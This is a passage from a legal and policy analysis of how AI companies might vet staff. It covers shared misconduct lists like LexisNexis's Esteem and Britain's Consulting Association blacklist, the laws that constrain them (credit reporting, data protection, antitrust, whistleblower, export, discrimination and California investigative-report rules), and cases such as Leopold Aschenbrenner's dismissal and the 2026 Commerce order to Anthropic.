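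When another member looked up an applicant, LexisNexis compared personal details to check that it had the right person. It called a match "verified", although this check did not establish that the person had stolen anything. It then scored the applicant against criteria agreed with the member and labelled anyone below a threshold "noncompetitive". The member received a report of the match and the score but not the signed statement.

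In 2008, the discount chain Forman Mills accused Keesha Goode, a cashier, of not charging a former employee for $34.97 of goods. Store staff questioned her for nearly two hours, and she wrote a statement because, she said, she feared going to jail. She maintains that she stole nothing. Forman Mills fired her and sent the statement to Esteem. When she applied to Family Dollar the next year, LexisNexis sent her a warning letter on Family Dollar's letterhead. She disputed the entry and asked for her whole file. LexisNexis replied that the report was accurate and enclosed another copy of it.

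Victoria Goodman signed a statement for Dollar General in 2006, then worked at Rite Aid for three years. When she applied for a promotion there, Rite Aid searched the Esteem database and fired her. Her statement was in two sets of handwriting, one describing a theft and the other reading "I really thought I bought the fan". Rite Aid reinstated her after she filed a union grievance.

Lawyers chose these two women to represent a large group, so their cases do not show how often Esteem was wrong. Richard Mellor, vice president for loss prevention at the National Retail Federation, told the *New York Times* (reprinted in The Bend Bulletin) that stores trained their security staff carefully to get accurate admissions. But according to Courthouse News, one group of workers claimed that LexisNexis had no rules on what counted as an admission or how a store could obtain one. An engineer at an AI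 company could face similar pressure to sign an admission, for example to avoid a call to the police or to keep valuable shares.

### The lawsuits and the suspension of Esteem

DuBois let the women's case proceed. He found that LexisNexis's scoring could itself count as a decision against a worker, because the employers allegedly added no judgement of their own. He also called the signed statement the most important part of the file, since it was the only evidence of the theft and nobody could challenge the entry without it.

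The Federal Trade Commission (2013), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, closed its own inquiry into the database without action. Its staff had worried that people were signing admissions without realising that other employers might see them. First Advantage promised to make stores clearly warn people when they signed. The warning would help an honest worker decide whether to sign, although someone who was frightened might sign anyway.

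In August 2014, DuBois preliminarily approved a $2.38 million settlement, according to Law360's *LexisNexis, Retail Workers Get Nod For $2.38M Settlement*. LexisNexis agreed to suspend Esteem. Bucher (2014) reported that about 3,000 people who had disputed an entry, or had asked for a report and not received it, would get around $800 each. Others who had received a warning letter would get no money but could still sue individually.

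A man named Tsang had also sued over a similar entry. His employer had dismissed him after he admitted to refund fraud, but he said the company had coerced the admission, according to Orrick's *I Did It…But Don’t Tell!* (2014). Some businesses were already avoiding these databases. Home Depot stopped using Esteem in 2013, and the head of Sterling, a large background-check firm, said he would not sell such a product because it was "fraught with risk and inefficiency".

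### When a shared list falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The lawsuits relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that also covers reports about a person's character or reputation that employers use to decide whether to hire, promote or dismiss someone. Most of the law's duties fall on "consumer reporting agencies". The U.S. Code (2011) defines such an agency as anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply these reports to others, whether for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis".

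A shared list run by AI companies would almost certainly meet this definition. In a 2011 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission applied it to lenders that pool borrowers' details on a nonprofit basis. Storing only names, with a note to ask the previous employer for details, would not avoid the problem. The staff treated a list of names as a series of consumer reports if the compiler had chosen the names by a characteristic that employers or lenders use to make decisions.

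Two simpler arrangements fall outside the definition. A former employer that describes only its own experience of someone is not making a consumer report, so Company A could tell Company B directly about the engineer who copied weights. A messenger that delivers files without reading or keeping them is not a consumer reporting agency. Companies could therefore exchange references, much as British financial firms do, without most of the Act's burdens, though the engineer would also lose most of the Act's protections.

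If the companies did set up a central list, the Act would require the following steps when the engineer applied to Company B:

| Stage | What must happen | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Give the engineer a separate written notice and get written permission | Company B |
| Before the search | Certify to the list's operator that it has permission and will use the report lawfully | Company B |
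| When reporting | Follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible | The operator |
| Before a rejection | Give the engineer a copy of the report and a written summary of their rights | Company B |
| On the engineer's request | Disclose everything in the file | The operator |
| After a dispute | Investigate again, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what it cannot verify | The operator |

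The Federal Trade Commission tells employers that the notice cannot be part of the job application form. Under DuBois's reasoning, the operator might also have to send the report before a rejection if its own score effectively decided the outcome. The operator could avoid this by reporting facts and leaving the judgement to Company B, which would have to make it carefully.

A new investigation may achieve little if the operator only asks Company A whether it stands by its entry. Goode disputed her entry and got the same report. The operator of an AI list could require Company A to submit the access logs and the engineer's reply, so that someone could check the entry against them.

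The Act stops agencies from reporting most adverse information after seven years, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs with salaries of $75,000 or more. Almost every AI engineer earns more than that, so federal law would let agencies report a finding of carelessness for the rest of an engineer's career. California has a stricter law on such reports.

The Act would also protect Company A from most defamation claims over information disclosed under the Act's procedures, unless the company supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. In return, Company A could not report anything it had reason to believe was wrong, and it would have to investigate disputes that the operator passed on.

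### The exclusion for misconduct investigations

Companies often hire outside lawyers or investigators when they suspect an employee of wrongdoing. The Act's notice and consent rules could once have forced an employer to warn the suspect and ask permission first, giving a thief time to delete files. In 2003, Congress exempted certain workplace investigations from those rules, according to FindLaw's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing and Workplace Misconduct*. If the employer then acts against the employee, it must give them a summary of the findings but need not name its sources.

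The exclusion applies only if the report is shared with no one outside a limited set of recipients, which includes the employer, its agents, government bodies, and self-regulatory organisations with legal authority over the employer or employee, such as FINRA in the securities industry. Rival companies and trade associations without regulatory powers are not in that set.

Company A could therefore have an outside firm investigate the engineer in secret, but it would lose the exclusion if it sent the firm's report to a shared list. It would have to plan for this from the start, for example by writing its own account of what it established and letting the engineer see and answer that account before it goes into the database.

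### The Consulting Association's card index

Construction companies in Britain founded the Consulting Association in 1993, as an older blacklisting body, the Economic League, was closing down. Ian Kerr ran it from an office in Droitwich, in the Midlands. More than 40 companies used it, including Balfour Beatty, Carillion, Sir Robert McAlpine and Skanska. Members paid about £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each name they checked.

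Before hiring workers, a company sent their names to Kerr's office, where staff looked them up in a card index of 3,213 people and told the company about any match. Managers at the member companies supplied much of the information. The cards recorded union membership, strikes, political views and complaints about safety, and included press cuttings. One entry read "ex-shop steward, definite problem" (a shop steward represents union members at a workplace). Dave Smith, an engineer and union safety representative who had raised concerns about asbestos, later found that his file was 36 pages long.

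Unlike Esteem, the list was secret. Goode received a letter and could dispute the entry, whereas a blacklisted electrician heard only that the job had gone to someone else. The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking what the companies wrote, so a manager could list a worker who had complained about dangerous scaffolding as a troublemaker.

On 23 February 2009, officials from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, raided the premises and seized the cards. Kerr pleaded guilty to failing to register as a holder of personal data, and a court fined him £5,000. He later told a parliamentary committee that Sir Robert McAlpine had paid the fine. The regulator ordered 14 companies to change their practices but did not yet have the power to fine them.

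Workers got more from the civil courts, but only in 2016, seven years after the raid, when a group of major construction companies apologised and settled with hundreds of them. The union Unite said 256 of its members would share more than £10 million, or about £40,000 each. That is roughly seventy times the typical Esteem payment at the exchange rate of the time, though it may still be less than a skilled worker would lose over several years without steady work.

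Smith also lost an employment tribunal case against Carillion. The tribunal accepted that he had suffered for his union and safety work, but the law he relied on protected only employees, and he had worked through an agency. AI companies also use many contractors, so a promise not to punish staff for raising concerns would need to cover them explicitly.

### Britain's 2010 blacklisting regulations

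Parliament responded to the scandal with the Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010. They prohibit compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of people who have belonged to a trade union or taken part in its activities, if the purpose is to help employers discriminate against them. A worker who is refused a job because of such a list can claim compensation from a tribunal, with a minimum award of £5,000. Workers can also ask a court to stop someone from using the list.

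The regulations would not prohibit every unfair list of AI staff. They would allow a register of people who had leaked documents or copied weights if it had nothing to do with unions. They would also give little help to a researcher whom one company rejected for criticising a rival's safety record without involving a union. Few AI researchers belong to unions, so they would have to rely mainly on whistleblower and data protection law.

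### Data protection law in Britain and the EU

Anyone keeping such a list today would face stricter data protection rules than Kerr did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both laws require a company to have a legal basis for holding someone's data. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who needs the job cannot freely refuse. Companies would more likely rely on their "legitimate interests", and would have to show that the list was necessary and that its benefits outweighed the harm to the people on it.

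Some kinds of information need a further justification. Using data about union membership, political opinions or health is generally prohibited unless a specific exception applies, so much of Kerr's card index would be unlawful. EU law permits the use of data about criminal offences only under official control or where legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, and British law expressly extends this restriction to allegations. An entry stating that an engineer stole weights would therefore probably need a further justification even if the police were never involved.

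The rules would also make a secret list very hard to defend. An operator that obtains data about someone from another source must normally tell the person within a month, or sooner if it discloses the data to someone else. Exceptions apply, for instance where telling the person would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, but these could hardly justify years of silence. People can also ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and object to its use. Fines can reach €20 million in the EU and £17.5 million in Britain, or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

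A shared list can still be lawful. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a database in which member employers record staff who have committed fraud or similar dishonesty. An employer needs evidence strong enough to support a report to the police but does not need a conviction, and the entry normally lasts six years. These rules would fit deliberate theft of weights fairly well, but not the engineer in the invented case, whom Company A had no reason to think dishonest.

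### Antitrust limits on sharing staff records

Competition law is another constraint, because AI companies that share staff records also compete to hire the same people. In 2010, the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled without paying a fine, but a class action followed on behalf of about 64,000 workers, who argued that the agreements had held down their pay by depriving them of offers. They and Lucasfilm eventually paid $435 million to settle it.

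A list of suspect engineers could have a similar effect if the companies agreed not to hire anyone on it. In January 2025 guidelines on antitrust and workers, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department warned that an agreement between companies not to hire each other's staff can be a crime, even without a written contract. Companies can also break the law, according to the agencies, by exchanging information about pay or other terms of employment, including through a third party, if this is likely to harm competition.

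Sharing facts about misconduct is easier to justify. In 1925, the Supreme Court accepted that cement makers could warn one another about customers who were cheating them, partly because each company remained free to decide whom to supply. The case concerned customers rather than workers, and it would not protect a hidden agreement. But it suggests that AI companies would be safer if they shared only specific findings and each made its own hiring decisions. They should keep salaries, job offers and research projects out of the files.

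Even a search can reveal competitive information. If Company B looks up an engineer who still works at Company A, and Company A can see the search, Company A learns that the engineer is thinking of leaving. It could then make a counter-offer or take the engineer off sensitive work. To prevent this, the operator could hide searches from the company that supplied the record and allow searches only after a conditional job offer.

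### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

Even the strictest antitrust rules would not stop a company from using an accurate entry to punish a critic. Aschenbrenner's case is a useful test because he and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but disagree about why he lost his job. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He had also warned some board members that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies.

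OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had accused him and a colleague of leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had given him a formal warning for taking his security memo to the board, and later told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

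Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak consisted of sending three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comments, after he had removed anything sensitive. He said this was normal practice at the time. OpenAI considered one line confidential because it referred to planning for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the company's leaders had discussed similar timelines in public. He said OpenAI had also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation.

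OpenAI rejects his explanation. A spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of its security and said that, before he joined, the company had dealt with the break-in he mentioned and told the board about it.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. OpenAI might have dismissed anyone who sent out that document, or it might have ignored the document if its author had not annoyed senior people. Both sides might accept that a shared list entry reading "dismissed for disclosing confidential information" was accurate, but Company B would still not know whether it described a careless employee, a leaker or someone who had warned that model weights were easy to steal.

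The same entry could also deter other people from reporting concerns. Employees at a leading AI company have only a few comparable employers, so some will keep quiet if they think a complaint might lead to an investigation and then an entry that every rival can read. The company could then miss the warnings it most needs, as the Air National Guard did when Teixeira's colleagues withheld their concerns about him from security officials.

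### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some protection that Aschenbrenner did not have. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by strong evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

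SB 53 covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, not contractors or other staff. It might have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board if his role qualified and he could link weak security to a catastrophe. It would probably not have protected him for sending the document to outside researchers, since they are not among the permitted recipients. If OpenAI's account is right, the law would therefore not have prevented his dismissal.

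An older Californian statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of law to the authorities or to certain people within their company. It also forbids an employer to retaliate against someone for a protected report they made in a previous job. Company B might break this rule if it rejected an applicant because of such a report, although the section refers to employees, so it is less certain that applicants can rely on it. But an entry that mentioned only a breach of confidentiality would hide the fact that the applicant had made a protected report, both from Company B and from the applicant's lawyers.

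The EU's whistleblower directive explicitly prohibits industry-wide blacklisting as a form of retaliation, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A developer with staff in Europe would need to make sure that no entry on a shared list arose from a protected report.

### Narrow entry criteria and appeals

Supporters of a shared list could reply that the Esteem and Consulting Association lists were badly designed. They could limit an AI list to people who knowingly moved model weights out of approved systems or helped someone else do so. Each entry would need evidence such as access logs, and the accused engineer would see the entry and respond before anyone else could read it. An independent panel would hear appeals, and the rules would ban mention of complaints, union activity or political views. Entries would expire after a fixed period.

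These criteria would include the engineer who copied weights to a rented server. They would exclude Aschenbrenner, whichever account of his dismissal is true, and Linwei Ding, who stole chip and data centre designs but no weights. Extending the list to "confidential documents" would bring in both men. The companies could also require further signs of theft, such as large numbers of files, a hidden second job or transfers to a rival. Ding took many files and hid his outside work, whereas Aschenbrenner would show none of these signs. But a thief who took one crucial design might show few of them too, so the companies would have to accept missing some thieves in order to protect critics.

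Appeals would help most against false entries and less against selective investigation, in which a company looks harder for violations by people it dislikes. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, a fifth of whom have at some point committed a violation that qualifies for the list. It investigates all 20 of its outspoken critics but only 2 percent of everyone else, chosen at random. It will find about four violators among the critics and four among the other 980 employees. The critics make up 2 percent of the staff but half of the entries, even though they are no more likely than their colleagues to have broken the rule. A narrower rule would produce fewer entries, but the critics' share would stay the same.

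A panel that asked only whether each person broke the rule would uphold all eight entries. To detect the bias, it would need to know what prompted each investigation and how the company treated other people who did the same thing. The company holds the records that would show this and might resist handing them over, particularly if they describe weaknesses in its security. Secrecy could also make it harder for engineers to defend themselves, because the best evidence that a transfer was harmless may describe a system they have promised not to discuss.

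An AI company may fill a post within weeks, while a fair hearing could take months. If Company B can see the entry during the appeal, an innocent engineer may lose the job before the panel clears them, but if the entry is hidden, a guilty engineer may have access to Company B's weights before the panel rules. The operator could tell Company B only that a dispute is pending and let it hire the engineer for work without weight access, but a cautious employer might choose another candidate.

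## Checking AI staff for foreign ties under export, privacy and discrimination law

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, however carefully the company had vetted them. It lasted less than three weeks, but the department could issue a similar order about any company's next model.

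AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so they have good reason to check for foreign ties. Export law requires them to distinguish between people by citizenship, but discrimination law limits how much they can do this. California law lets staff see much of what an outside investigator reports about them.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on exports that an adversary's military intelligence services could use, but did not explain why these models needed the restriction.

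In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the flaw minor. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

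Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its foreign employees lost access too. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed those employees to use Mythos 5 again, and did the same for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June, when he withdrew all the controls. The order had kept foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for eighteen days.

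Lutnick's public explanation for relaxing the controls was about the models' safeguards and the risk that the technology would be diverted to an adversary. He did not mention any new check on the employees. Better vetting might not have prevented the order to Anthropic or ended it sooner.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if they received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer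 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### When sharing information with a colleague is an export

The order relied partly on a much older rule about "deemed exports". Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it. The release can happen by email, by telephone or in conversation.

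The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rule, treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). An Indian citizen who later also becomes a British citizen therefore counts as British, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

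The rule does not count US citizens, permanent residents, or refugees and asylum holders with protected status as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, was a permanent resident, so the rule would not have limited what OpenAI could show him.

The rule applies only to controlled technology, and it is not always clear what counts as controlled at an AI company. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule extending export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it. Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology too. For example, a tester checking how dangerous an unreleased model is might ask it about weapons and receive a restricted technical design. If the tester is a foreign person, the company may have made an export without a licence, even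 though nobody stored the design in a file.

When an employee needs a licence, the company applies for that person and submits their résumé. Officials assess it for diversion risk and can attach conditions to an approval. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries work without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules on weapons technology, are stricter, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

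A licence also belongs to the company that applied for it, so an employee cannot take it to a new job. If a foreign engineer moves from Company A to Company B, Company B has to apply for its own licence before it can give the engineer the same kind of access.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have managed these rules for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures stating who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The bureau expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

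Just Security recommends that AI companies adapt these plans in two ways. They should record what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, since an ordinary log of opened files would miss information that a model generates on demand. They should also match the depth of vetting to the harm that a person's access could cause:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Citizenship or immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
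| Using unreleased models, or testing them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities | A review of the person's contacts with certain countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and adjudication under criteria adapted from US security clearances |

A technology control plan would ask much less of most people than the SL5 draft's long disclosure form does.

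A plan would also limit licence applications to a few jobs. But jobs at AI companies change quickly, and a researcher may join a weapons-related test for only a week. The plan would fail if the company updated the researcher's permissions before checking their status.

### Foreign contacts and citizenship

The second check in the table uses a method from section 126.18 of the arms regulations. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence technology. In certain cases, the employer can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The section covers employees of foreign companies already allowed to receive American technology, so an AI company in California would be using the test voluntarily and would still need any licence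 the law required.

The following invented engineers show how differently the two approaches can treat people:

| Engineer | Export rule for civilian technology | Contacts check |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa who has not visited China for ten years and has no close family or business there | The company may need a licence | Little to find |
| A Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese, who part-owns a supplier in Beijing and visits it twice a year | A release counts as an export to Canada, which needs a licence much less often | Regular travel and a business tie |
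| A permanent resident whom an official from her home country often invites to dinner | No licence needed | Continuing contact with a government agent |
| An American-born citizen whom a foreign military laboratory secretly pays | No licence needed | A financial tie, if investigators find it |

The contacts check better identifies who might come under pressure, but it depends heavily on honest answers. The American with the secret salary presumably will not declare it, and the company cannot search foreign bank accounts.

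Section 126.18 covers countries under US arms restrictions, such as China, Russia and Iran, but not Saudi Arabia. A company that copied that list unchanged would not have asked about the contact with a Saudi royal that prosecutors allege in Alfozan's case.

Most contacts are innocent. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff regularly talk to relatives in one of the listed countries, and one of the 200 is an infiltrator. Rejecting everyone with such contacts would remove the infiltrator and 199 loyal people. The company needs to consider who the contact is and what they could ask for. A weekly call to a retired parent is ordinary, but a parent who runs a state weapons laboratory would justify more questions.

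### Discrimination by citizenship and national origin

Two federal laws limit what a company can do with the answers. One is 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which forbids employers with at least four staff to reject or dismiss certain people because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. An employer may still require a particular status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

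The export rules take part of their definition of a foreign person from section 1324b. A company therefore needs no licence to employ a permanent resident or refugee on controlled civilian work, and cannot use the deemed-export rule to justify turning them away. Section 1324b does not give people on temporary work visas the same protection, so it would not stop a company from reserving a post for citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees, although other civil rights laws might. Reserving the post for citizens alone would be unlawful unless an exception applied.

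The other law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 staff and prohibits discrimination by race or national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not prohibit discrimination by citizenship unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that rejected an American citizen because she was born in Shanghai would take a serious legal risk.

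Title VII's national security exception covers only requirements under a security programme established by statute or executive order, so a company's own technology control plan would probably not qualify.

An employer can be penalized for how it tries to follow export law. In April 2023, the Justice Department announced a settlement under which General Motors would pay $365,000 in civil penalties. General Motors had combined its export checks with the separate process for confirming that new employees may work in the United States. The department found that the company had made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport, which it had no legal reason to require. The company also had to separate the two processes and train its staff.

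An AI company could avoid this mistake by asking everyone offered the same job the same question about export status, and keeping the answers separate from its work permit checks. It should also ask everyone with the same access about foreign contacts, including people born in the United States.

Asking every applicant the same questions about foreign ties can still disadvantage immigrants, who are more likely to have relatives abroad. If a rejected applicant sued, the company might have to show that the check was necessary for the job. Showing this would be easier for the twenty or so people who can copy weights than for an entire research department.

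### California's law on investigators' reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Legislators wrote in section 1786 of the California Civil Code that such firms needed to act fairly, impartially and with respect for privacy.

If Company B hires investigators to look into an applicant's foreign contacts, section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires it to first give the applicant a document that contains only the required disclosure, which names the investigators and describes the nature and scope of their work. The applicant must then authorise the report in writing and can tick a box to receive a copy. If the report reaches Company B on a Monday, the copy must go out by Thursday, even if it contains a finding that the applicant's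 business partner is a foreign spy.

The California law goes further than the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act because it also lets applicants who get the job ask for the report.

An employer that breaks the rules on the disclosure form can owe the person at least $10,000, though this minimum does not apply in class actions. A court can add legal costs, and punitive damages if the violation was grossly negligent or wilful, as the California Court of Appeal (2026) explained in *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart*. Parsonage accepted a sales associate job in 2018, subject to a background check, and later sued over the form. The court held that she did not have to prove the violation had harmed her, according to AALRR's *California Court Allows Case to Move Forward* (2026).

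These notice and copy rules do not apply if an employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. Google could therefore have hired investigators to look into Linwei Ding in December 2023 without warning him. A company that routinely checks an applicant's contacts has no such suspicion, so it must follow the full procedure.

### Consent for repeated and continuous checks

It is less clear whether one signature can cover several years of checks. The human resources association SHRM reads California law as requiring new consent for each report during employment, unless the employer suspects misconduct. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019) described the law as "ambiguous" on this point and would have let an employee authorise repeated reports with one signature. As of May 2025, section 1786.16 did not include that change.

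This is a minor burden for a company that rechecks staff every 13 months, as the SL5 draft proposes for its most sensitive jobs. With 1,000 staff in California, it would need about 920 signatures a year, but if it bought monthly reports on them, it would need 12,000 under SHRM's reading. Staff would probably sign without reading, which would make the consent almost meaningless.

Continuous vetting is even harder to fit into the law, because nobody knows in advance when a search will produce an alert. If each alert counts as a new report, the company would have to ask for a signature before receiving it. A cautious company could seek fresh consent at fixed intervals and have the outside firm deliver its results then, but it would lose much of the speed that makes continuous vetting useful. Between those deliveries, it could keep using its own network logs.

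### Checks by the company's own staff

A company can avoid some of these rules by using its own investigators. The disclosure and copy requirements in section 1786.16 apply to reports from outside firms. If Company B's security team interviews the applicant's former colleagues itself, that section does not require it to send the applicant its notes. Another section of the same law covers public records that an employer collects itself. The employer must normally provide copies within seven days unless the person waives the right, and must provide them despite a waiver if it rejects the person because of them.

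The California Consumer Privacy Act has also fully covered staff and job applicants since 2023. They can ask a large company what personal information it holds about them and have errors corrected, subject to exceptions. The Act treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive information, and people can limit some uses of it. A contacts check is therefore less visible when done in-house, but the people checked may still find out about it.

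Other California rules limit particular vetting methods. An employer generally cannot demand access to someone's personal social media accounts, though it may ask for relevant material while investigating misconduct. It cannot use credit reports for most jobs, but jobs with access to trade secrets are an exception, and these should include jobs with access to model weights. Other states have their own rules, so a company with offices in several states may need more than one version of the same check.

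The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing someone for refusing one. The government can test its own staff and, for counterintelligence purposes, some employees of defence and intelligence contractors. Ordinary work on a commercial AI model would not fall under these exceptions.

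The Act makes a limited exception for investigations of theft or similar losses. If weights disappeared, a company could ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to them and the company reasonably suspected that person. It would have to explain its suspicion in writing at least 48 hours before the test, and it could not dismiss the employee on the result alone. The company probably loses little by being unable to test everyone, because when spies are rare, many innocent people would fail.

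### Tom Lyons's objection to the California law

In April 2026, Tom Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee that California's law on investigators' reports stops companies from checking for foreign influence. Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities counter economic espionage. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) wrote that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

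His concern is reasonable where a report reveals how investigators work. A foreign intelligence service could send several applicants to a company, collect their reports and learn which cover stories failed. It might also identify a source, such as a former colleague who described a secret meeting. A firm that expects the applicant to read its report may leave out the details that matter most.

But the law allows such a check if the company gives notice, gets consent and provides a copy on request. The company can also use its own investigators for the most sensitive interviews, and it needs neither notice nor consent once it suspects someone of wrongdoing. "Prevents" is therefore too strong, but the law does discourage companies from hiring outside specialists, who often know more about foreign front companies than an AI developer's security team.

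Lyons also pointed out that an employer may have no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. He proposed that the government publish a list of foreign organisations that recruit insiders and make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them. An employer could then ask applicants about specific organisations instead of their ancestry, and dismiss someone who had taken such money. The list would cover only known organisations, though, and a foreign intelligence service can set up a new front company once an old one is listed.

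### Letting people see what a company holds on them

Showing people the findings is fair, and it also helps catch mistakes. Different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator may attribute a stranger's military job to an applicant. The investigator may never notice the error, but the applicant can correct it in a minute. An accurate finding can also mislead, for example if a payment from a Chinese university was a prize for a student paper. Even the government, which has far better records, has written Statements of Reasons that its own reviewers rejected as inaccurate.

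A company could protect its sources without hiding the whole accusation. It could tell an applicant, "We believe you own part of this supplier and have met this official," and invite a reply without saying how it learned this. Nuclear plants already protect their sources in a similar way. This would not work if only one person could have known the fact, because stating it would expose that person. Such cases should be uncommon, and most of a contacts check concerns travel, jobs and investments the applicant already knows about.

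### The offer of government help in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to partner with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things the partnerships "may include".

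The wording requires the agencies to develop partnerships, but none of these has to include vetting. It does not specify which staff the agencies could check, which records they could search or whether an employee could appeal, and it does not give any company a right to receive help.

The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require them to announce the partnerships, so a company could be receiving help with vetting without outsiders knowing. But the passing of the deadline is not evidence that any agency has started vetting AI staff.

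A company might hesitate to accept because the same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company in such a dispute may not want the government to influence whom it employs.

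### Government-held findings

Just Security suggests that officials keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send the company only a recommendation about access. The company could then benefit from intelligence it could never obtain alone. This would also avoid much of the conflict with California law, because the company would not receive a detailed report that it might have to copy.

The recommendation could also carry over when an engineer changes employers, which would help most against foreign spies. It would not help with the engineer who carelessly copied weights unless Company A told the government what had happened.

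One wrong recommendation could shut an engineer out of every leading AI company without the engineer ever learning why. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer had lost his job at a US defence contractor after officials withdrew his clearance, partly because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to withdraw it without letting him confront his accusers. An executive order the next year set out hearing rights for contractors' staff.

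An AI scheme would need a similar process, with an unclassified summary of the reasons and a reviewer outside the agency that made the recommendation. Even then, some accusations would depend on intelligence that officials refused to reveal. To limit the damage, companies could use government checks only for people able to copy weights, and could find other work for anyone the officials rejected.

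Government help would not remove a company's duties under discrimination law either. If officials routinely advised against people of Chinese origin, a company that followed the advice without question could still face a claim under Title VII.

### Narrow federal preemption

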